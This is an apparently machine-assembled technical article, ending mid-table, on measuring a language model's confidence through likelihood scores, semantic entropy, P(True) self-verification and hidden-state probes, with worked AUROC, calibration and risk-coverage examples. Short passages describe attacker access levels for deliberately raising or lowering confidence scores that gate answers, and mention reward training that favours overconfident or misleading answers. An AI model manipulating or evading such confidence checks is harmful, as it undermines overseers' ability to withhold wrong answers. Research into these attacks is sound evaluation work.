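# Measuring a language model's confidence from token probabilities, self-verification and hidden-state probes, and how far each measure can be manipulated

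## What a confidence signal is and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question whether or not it learned enough in training to answer correctly, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence signal is a number, taken from the model or its output, that should be higher when the answer is correct. Engineers use these signals to decide which answers to withhold. Researchers test them by measuring how well they separate right answers from wrong ones and, more recently, how easily someone can deliberately raise or lower them.

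Some papers instead compute an uncertainty score, where a high value means doubt. Flipping the sign makes a high value mean confidence, but the two scores still describe different things, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). An uncertainty score describes how unstable the model's behaviour is on a question, while a confidence score applies to one particular answer.

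### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole long word. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting with single characters, finding the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adding that pair as a new piece, and repeating until the vocabulary is big enough. Common words end up as one token and rare names as several. Many confidence signals work token by token, so it matters that a one-word answer can be four or five tokens long.

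The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the text up to that point and adds it to the token's vector. A feed-forward block then transforms the updated vector and adds the result to it. The token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 2,800 hidden states, each a few thousand numbers long.

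The model predicts the next token only after its final layer, by multiplying the last token's final hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that this step does not use the final states of the earlier tokens. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything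 before it.

All of these are probabilities of particular wordings. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and a model that has learned a popular misconception may put nearly all of its probability on a false answer. Researchers therefore have to test whether answers with higher probabilities are more often true.

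### Where a signal comes from, and who can read it

Confidence can be measured at almost every stage of this computation. Likelihood scores are computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Agreement scores measure how similar the model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times; semantic entropy, a well-known example, first groups the answers by meaning. In self-verification, a new prompt gives the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct, and the signal is the probability the model assigns to "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) computes this probability from the logits at the last position of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. Verbalized confidence is what the model writes beside its answer, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict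 whether the answer is correct. Stability scores measure how much the answer changes when the model's internal state is altered slightly.

The token at which a probe reads the hidden state limits what the probe can measure. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet given an answer, so the probe can only estimate whether the model knows it, which researchers write as P(IK), for "I know". At the last token of the answer, the hidden state also reflects the answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, use a probe of each kind on models that take an image along with text.

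Which of these readings someone can take depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the weights, and therefore the hidden states and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change any chosen output. Black-box access means seeing only the text. Wang and Zhang point out that many commercial models are offered through interfaces that hide both logits and hidden states, which leaves stated confidence and repeated sampling as the main options. Some interfaces return token probabilities but not hidden states, so likelihood scores can be used but probes cannot.

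An attacker's access to the model is separate from the operator's. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe increasing levels of attacker access. With transfer access, the attacker prepares an attack on another model and relies on it also working on the target. With query access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the score. With gradient access, the attacker can calculate directly which change to the input will do the most harm.

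### The confidence gate

In a deployed system, the signal usually feeds a confidence gate, which accepts the answer if the signal meets a threshold. Otherwise, the system may abstain, defer to a person, look the answer up or pass the question to a stronger model. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against refusals, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 gave selective prediction its modern form.

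That form needs two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions on which the gate accepts the answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a function that equals 1 when the score $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the threshold $\tau$ is the only adjustable setting. Raising it normally lowers selective risk but also reduces coverage.

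Suppose three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three wrong answers have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.75 accepts two answers, both correct, so coverage is one third and selective risk is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds the wrong answer scored 0.7, which raises selective risk to one third. Lowering it to 0.35 adds the correct answer scored 0.4, and selective risk falls to one quarter. Any threshold low enough to accept all three correct answers also accepts the wrong answer scored 0.7.

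### AUROC by hand

Every figure in that example depends on the chosen threshold. To compare signals without choosing one, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that a gate accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the threshold moves across its full range. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is how *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC.

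AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The six answers, three correct and three wrong, form nine such pairs. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 rank above all three wrong ones, which are at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer at 0.4 ranks above 0.3 and 0.2 but below 0.7. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.89. A signal that carries no information scores about 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and one that ranks every wrong answer above every correct one scores 0.

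The count uses only the order of the scores, so dividing all six by ten leaves AUROC at 0.89, even though the new scores could not reasonably be read as probabilities of being right.

Published AUROCs do not always compare the same kinds of pairs. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies probes for faulty tool calls, gives high scores to errors rather than to correct calls. This is the same measure with the direction of the scores reversed. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports two AUROCs for one judge. The first measures whether the judge's probability ranks fabricated responses above sound ones, and the second measures whether the judge is more confident in its correct decisions than in its errors. A high value on the first does not guarantee a high value on the second.

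### Calibration is a different property

Someone who sees a score of 0.8 will probably take it to mean that answers like this one are right 80% of the time. A signal for which this holds at every level is calibrated. The usual test sorts answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the mean score in each bin with the accuracy in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin out of $N$ in all:

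$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{mean\ score}_b\right|$$

The ECE is 0.35 with ten bins, where each of the six answers has its own bin, and 0.08 with two bins, split at 0.5. The signal is the same in both cases, which is a reason to distrust small differences in ECE, especially on small samples.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where 1 stands for correct and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Its use lies mainly in a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

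Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between a score and the accuracy of the answers with that score, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the mean squared gap between the accuracy at each score and the overall accuracy. It is large when the signal divides the answers into groups with very different accuracies. Uncertainty equals *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy, so it is 0.25 when half the answers are correct.

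If all six answers instead get a score of 0.5, ECE is zero, because half of them are correct and the score matches the accuracy. But all nine pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and a gate can only accept every answer or none. Reliability and resolution are both zero, which leaves a Brier score of 0.25. A slightly better signal might give 2/3 to the top three answers of the original order and 1/3 to the bottom three. This signal also has zero ECE, but it has some resolution.

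| Scores for the same six answers | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Original scores divided by ten | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| 2/3 for the top three, 1/3 for the rest | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two signals in the table that sort answers worst look flawless by ECE. The same thing happens with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals on 842 questions that Qwen2.5 models answered correctly 28% of the time. The models' stated confidence had a better ECE than the agreement of ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence got its low ECE by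 staying close to the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.5 after calibration.

Calibration is still useful. Luo and colleagues observe that with a perfectly calibrated score, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.8 knows without further testing that fewer than one in five accepted answers will be wrong. They argue that a gate does not need this guarantee, because it works perfectly even on badly calibrated scores as long as every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Calibration is also easier to repair afterwards than ranking, because rescaling the scores can correct their calibration, but no rescaling that preserves their order can improve the ranking.

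### The risk-coverage curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) evaluates a signal by the errors a gate would accept when using it. If the six answers are accepted one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, the error rates among the accepted answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2. Their mean, 0.25, is the AURC. Lower is better, and a perfect order would have given 0.19. A random order gives 0.5 on average, because rejecting answers at random doesn't change the expected error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this random baseline to put its own AURC values on a relative scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as an estimate of the expected error rate of a gate whose coverage is picked at random.

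AURC penalizes confident errors most. In an equivalent formula that Luo and colleagues use, each wrong answer has a weight, which is larger the higher its confidence ranks. Among the six answers, the wrong one with confidence 0.7 has a weight of 0.95 and the wrong one with 0.2 has a weight of 0.17, so most of the AURC comes from the first. This makes AURC suitable for a gate, because confident errors are the ones that get through.

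A more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its signal ranks answers no better, because there are fewer errors to average. AURCs from different papers may also not be comparable, because authors draw the risk-coverage curve differently. Phalod, for example, starts it at zero coverage with a risk of 1 and joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.29 instead of 0.25 for the six answers.

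### What an AUROC leaves out

An operator has to choose a threshold for the gate, and AUROC doesn't determine which one to use. The central problem in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) is how to choose a threshold that keeps risk below a limit while letting the model answer as much as possible. Even with a respectable AUROC, reducing errors can mean discarding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which it describes as consistent with the average in the literature. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% with that signal means discarding 52% of the correct answers.

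AUROC also doesn't depend on how often a model errs, which helps when comparing signals across models with different error rates. But the share of accepted answers that are correct does depend on the error rate. If a gate accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, 80% of the accepted answers are correct when the model is wrong half the time. With the same gate and the same AUROC, that share is 97% for a model that is wrong one time in ten and 31% for one that is wrong nine times in ten. Khanmohammadi and colleagues test on pools of 1,000 items, half answered correctly and half wrongly. To measure a gate's practical effect, they set the threshold so that 10% of wrong answers are accepted on unaltered images, and reweight the results to each model's natural error rate. If a paper reports only results from balanced pools, readers have to do this reweighting themselves.

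Extreme base rates make AUROC noisy too. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small on-device models answered only 12 (6%) and 5 (2.5%) of 200 trivia questions correctly. The 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On one of the models, the best detector, a simple word-overlap baseline, had an AUROC of 0.84, which was not statistically distinguishable from the runner-up's 0.72.

The test also depends on how answers are labelled correct or incorrect. Researchers rarely check thousands of answers by hand. Instead, they use a formula that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, or they ask another language model to judge. According to a formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), if labels are wrong at random with probability *p*, the measured AUROC is the true AUROC times (1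 − 2*p*), plus *p*. With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.89 would be measured as 0.81. In a large sample, these errors affect all signals in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change.

Systematic errors do more damage. A long answer has a low total probability because that probability is the product of more numbers below 1, and several word-overlap measures also give long answers lower scores. When a signal and its labels share such a bias, they agree for a reason unrelated to truth. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone performed competitively with real confidence signals under word-overlap labels, but came last when language models judged the answers. On 450 answers that four people had each rated, the language models' judgments also matched the human ratings more closely than the word-overlap labels did.

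The type of label can change which signal scores best. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same signals from a Llama model on the NQ-Open question set under both kinds of label. With word-overlap labels, Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's internal representations vary across repeated answers, led with 0.816, ahead of semantic entropy (0.778) and perplexity (0.709), a likelihood score. With a language model as judge, Eigenscore fell to 0.686, behind semantic entropy (0.742) and perplexity (0.700). Judges are also noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's mean result can reach 0.04, so a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 under one judge is weak evidence that a method is better.

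Even a sound grader needs a rule for what counts as an error. For long answers, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examines a grade that combines accuracy with a quota of 32 supported claims. A response with ten true claims and no false ones gets 0.476, so it counts as an error at a cutoff of 0.5. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that a token limit had distorted his own earlier labels on school mathematics. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of the readable answers at 448 tokens. Many of the answers labelled wrong had only been cut off, and a probe trained on such labels can score well by predicting length.

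AUROC usually pools answers to different questions, and models get hard questions wrong more often. A signal that only detects hard questions could therefore reach a high AUROC without distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Kirin also compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. On 1,164 logic questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the hidden states. The probe still scored the correct answer higher in 74% of same-question pairs, but there were only 73 pairs.

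## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

The cheapest confidence signals use numbers that a model computes anyway while it writes. Suppose the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 when the model chose them. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole answer in that exact wording. For long answers the product becomes inconveniently small, so researchers add logarithms instead. With $q$ for the question, $t_j$ for token number $j$ of the answer and $L$ for the number of tokens, the summed and length-averaged log-likelihoods are

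$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

In the example, the natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, so the sum is −1.02 and the average is −0.34. Raising *e* to the sum gives back 0.36, and raising it to the average gives 0.71, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Perplexity is $\exp(-s_{\text{avg}})$, here 1.41, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means higher confidence, and perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the average does.

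### Length and normalization

Suppose a second answer is a single token with probability 0.6. It has a higher total probability than the three-token answer (0.6 versus 0.36) but a lower geometric mean (0.6 versus 0.71). The probabilities alone can't determine which ranking is better.

Averaging removes the sum's penalty on long answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that it also assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. That is doubtful for trivia, where the right answer is usually a word or two and a long answer may itself be a sign of uncertainty. In their tests, averaging had a large effect on CoQA, which has questions about a given passage with both short and long answers, and no effect on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are nearly all short.

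Averaging can also hide a low-probability token. If 19 tokens of a 20-token sentence have probability 0.99 and one has 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.88, well above the 0.71 of the first example. That one token may be the date or name that the question asked for, so some scores weight the tokens. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 methods. One multiplies each log-probability by the token's importance for answering the question, and another uses a small trained network to combine the question, the tokens and their probabilities.

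In multiple-choice tests, averaging log-probabilities over tokens also makes questions with long options look harder than they are. Phalod scores every option by its log-likelihood, applies softmax to the scores, and takes the highest resulting probability as the confidence. If two options differ by 3 in total log-probability, summed scores give a confidence of 0.95. Averaged scores give 0.73 if both options are three tokens long, and 0.57 if both are ten tokens long. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Phalod measured an AUROC of 0.555 for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged scores and 0.753 with summed ones. The gap is large, although each rule was judged on the answers it selected itself, so the two figures cover somewhat different sets of right and wrong answers. But averaging did better for a DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, with an AUROC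 of 0.614 against 0.578 for summing.

### Entropy and margin

A likelihood score uses only the probability of the token the model chose. Token entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at one position, and the margin uses the two largest probabilities in it:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v),\qquad m_t=p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The margin is large when the most likely token is much more probable than the second. The two measures can give opposite results. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and the margin is 0. If one token has 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each, the entropy rises to 1.04 and the margin to 0.25, so confidence is lower by entropy but higher by margin. The top probability is 0.5 in both cases.

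Both formulas also work on the options of a multiple-choice question and, in principle, on complete answers. But open questions have too many possible answers to list, and the most probable ones often mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues tested the margin between the two best complete answers that a search procedure found, using a 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA. The AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. When they inspected the answers, they found that the margin between two phrasings of one answer was often about the same as the margin between two different answers.

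### What a token probability mixes together

In the opening example, the 0.5 in the middle of the answer may reflect uncertainty between two facts, which a confidence signal should measure, or only between two phrasings of the same fact. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model asked for the capital of France. If it gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy is 0.94. If the 0.4 goes to "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.33.

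Post-training also changes the probabilities. Developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to follow instructions, first on example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and often afterwards on human preferences or other rewards. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why base models tend to be calibrated. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative log-probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on a recognizable group of questions the model gives its favourite answers 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would lower the penalty, so training should close the gap. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. Their explanation assumes that pretraining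 finds these improvements, which is plausible mainly where the model could predict its own answer before it starts writing. Training on rewards puts no comparable pressure on the model to close the gap.

The experiments fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models of many sizes. They drew 50 answers to each question and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version trained further on preferred and rejected answers.

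Results from one family of models can't show that supervised fine-tuning is harmless to calibration in general. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) treats it, too, as a source of miscalibration, and reports that label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right token to the others, reduced the miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. Reward models may partly explain the miscalibration from reward training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models in one common procedure favour highly confident responses whether or not they are correct.

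All of this concerns calibration. A post-trained model whose probabilities are all too high can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Repeated sampling is one way around the wording problem. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined it and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

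The procedure starts by drawing several answers to the same question, usually ten. The draws differ only in the random numbers that select the tokens. A setting called temperature controls how varied the answers are. It divides the logits before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely tokens. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, they have 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. The operator chooses the temperature, so agreement among samples depends partly on that choice.

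The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. A second language model judges this, and it sees the question too, because "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris". The model needs to compare each new answer with only the first member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgments by hand for each of two datasets and found 93% correct in one and about 95% in the other. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%.

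The last step computes the entropy over the groups $c$ instead of over the wordings:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

When token probabilities are available, $P(c)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the groups total 1. Otherwise, $P(c)$ is the group's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version, which uses only the text of the answers, performs about as well.

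Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten samples with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30. A simpler signal is the share of samples that agree with the answer the user will see. This agreement is 0.7 if the answer belongs to the group of seven and 0.2 if it belongs to the group of two. The semantic entropy is 0.80 either way, because it describes the question rather than any one answer. Conversely, if the groups were 7, 1, 1 and 1, the agreement of the leading answer would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

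Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model expresses the leading meaning 70% of the time, ten samples will contain between five and nine such answers in about 92% of runs, so the same question can score 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Ties are also common, since agreement out of ten has only 11 possible values, and a gate cannot rank the questions on which all ten samples agree.

In the original study, which used OPT, an early open model with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, and entropy with length-averaged likelihoods had 0.80. Counting the groups gave 0.79. The model produced an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of six chat models with five datasets, including biology questions and arithmetic word problems, and found a wider gap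 between semantic entropy (0.790) and entropy over wordings (0.691). The gap was probably wider partly because their models answered in full sentences, which can be rephrased in far more ways than the short TriviaQA answers of the first study.

Grouping introduces its own errors. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The grouping step separated them, so the question looked uncertain even though the samples did not contradict each other. Long texts need more preparation, because two drafts of a biography may cover different facts without disagreeing on any. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model break the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers and averaged the semantic entropy across the questions.

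Length-averaged likelihood and semantic entropy can also differ in how well a threshold set on one dataset works on another. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds on one dataset to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on TriviaQA was from that target. With Llama-3-8B, thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions were off by an average of 3 percentage points for length-averaged likelihood and 3.5 for semantic entropy. Thresholds set on school mathematics were off by 10 and 7 points. Sampling does not guarantee a stable threshold, since some scores based on the similarity of sampled answers were off by 17 to 19 points in the same test. With GPT-4o-mini, changing the dataset did not make the thresholds less accurate for either likelihood or semantic entropy.

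### How much the first token already shows

Sampling ten extra answers and grouping them takes more than ten times as much compute as generating a single answer. For short factual questions, much of that compute may be unnecessary. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 as the first token, about seven in ten samples at temperature 1 will begin with "Paris", so sampling only estimates a probability that the model has already computed.

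Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this idea with a score based on the entropy $H$ at the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale them to total 1 and compute

$$\phi_{\text{first}}=1-\frac{H}{\log 100}$$

so that 1 means a single token has all the probability and 0 means all 100 are equally likely. They compared it with the share of ten samples that had the same meaning as the model's main answer, and with a confidence from 0 to 100 that the model stated in words. The test used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model judged which answers were correct.

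| Questions | Model | First token | Agreement in meaning | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

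The first token had a higher AUROC than sampled agreement in all six rows, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The mean lead was 0.027, which a different judge could also produce. This supports Gabriel and Wang's conclusion that one decode matches sampling on these questions. The two signals were strongly correlated, at 0.67 on average. Combining them raised AUROC by 0.021 on average and by 0.045 for Mistral on TriviaQA, so the samples contain a little extra information.

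These results depend on where in the answer the model commits to a candidate. When a reply begins with a name, the first token often settles which candidate the model gives. When it begins "The capital of Australia is", that happens several tokens later. Even a reply that begins with a name can hide uncertainty, because a model split between Thomas Edison and Thomas Jefferson can still give "Thomas" a high probability. Wording also affects the score, since a model that consistently answers Paris may still divide its first-token probability between "Paris" and "It's". Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short factual answers in English. They did not compare the score with the likelihood of the whole answer, so the study doesn't establish that the first token is the best of the signals that take little compute.

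### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling detects wrong answers that vary from one sample to the next. In a study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations and restrict their claims to them, excluding errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception, because training rewarded it for misleading people, or because its reasoning fails systematically.

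Agreement measures whether the model's answers match one another, not whether they are correct. If a model gives 95% of its probability to one wrong answer, ten samples will all contain that answer about 60% of the time, and the semantic entropy will then be zero, as it would be for a fact the model has learned perfectly. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the wrong answer's share of them settles at 95%. Lowering the temperature increases agreement. The first token's probability has the same weakness, and Gabriel and Wang warn that their score will not reliably identify falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability.

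Even with good calibration, one in twenty answers with 95% agreement is wrong, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish these from the correct ones. The share of wrong answers at that level is higher in a model that post-training has made overconfident. Agreement can also understate accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics, the most common final answer was almost always right, even when it had only a small lead over the others. Requiring strong agreement would therefore have rejected many correct answers.

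## Asking the model to check its own answer

Self-verification relies on the possibility that a model will label a wrong answer false when shown it and asked whether it is true, even if the model gives that same answer in every sample.

### How P(True) began

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the score as P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They used base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

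Kadavath and colleagues first checked whether the models could judge answers that someone else had supplied. Replacing the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" worked badly, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They got better results by taking the correct option and a random wrong one from each question and asking separately whether each was true. The largest model's probabilities matched how often the answers were true well, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

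They then used the same format on the models' own answers. The model first answers a question at temperature 1. A new prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a "proposed answer", lists "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the verdict. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as the continuation. Nothing in the prompt marks the answer as the model's own, and Kadavath and colleagues note that a model has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from someone else's.

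The tests covered trivia, missing words in a passage, arithmetic, school mathematics and short programs. The largest model's right and wrong answers got noticeably different scores, but the scores were poorly calibrated as probabilities. Many were close to 0.5, and in arithmetic nearly all were above 0.5. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt corrected most of the miscalibration but improved AUROC only a little.

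Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped more on short answers than on programs and written-out mathematics. This version combines self-verification with agreement, because the samples show which answer recurs. Agreement alone is especially weak on programs, because many different programs can solve the same problem. The larger models wrote more varied correct programs, so the entropy of their samples became a worse guide to whether they could solve the problem.

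The study also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. All of the P(True) results come from base models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well after further training. In a quick test on other tasks, a model trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely corrected this.

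### The score as computed now

A model can express one verdict with several tokens, such as "True", "TRUE" or "True" with a space in front. Phalod therefore adds up the probability of all the common variants. With $\ell_v$ for the logit of token $v$, and $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal F$ for the two sets of variants, the score $c$ is

$$\ell_{\text{True}}=\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal T}e^{\ell_v},\qquad \ell_{\text{False}}=\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal F}e^{\ell_v},\qquad c=\sigma(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})$$

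where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.20 with a space, 0.20 without one and 0.02 in capitals, while "False" has 0.17 with a space and 0.01 without. The totals are 0.42 and 0.18. The difference between their logarithms is 0.85, and the sigmoid of 0.85 is 0.70, which equals 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18). Counting only the variants with a space would give 0.54.

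The formula leaves out the other 0.40 of the probability, which belongs to tokens that are not verdicts. If the two totals were 0.042 and 0.018, the score would still be 0.70, although the model would almost certainly write something other than a verdict. The combined probability of the two words is therefore worth checking.

Computing the score takes one more pass through the model, over the question and the proposed answer, without generating new text. This uses much less compute than sampling ten answers, but more than likelihood scores, which need no extra pass.

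### Five small models on two tests

Phalod asked whether the extra pass is worth the extra computation. He tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers science, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. He took the option with the highest length-averaged likelihood as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one, then asked the same model whether that answer was correct. He used two prompts that differed only in their opening sentence. In the default prompt, he asked the model to check the answer, and in the other he described the task as an audit.

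The table gives accuracy, then the AUROC of each signal. The last column covers a different set of answers, those that summed likelihood selects.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Averaged likelihood | Self-verification, default | Self-verification, audit | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.602 | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.753 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.492 | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.693 |
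| ARC | Phi-2 | 0.534 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.693 |
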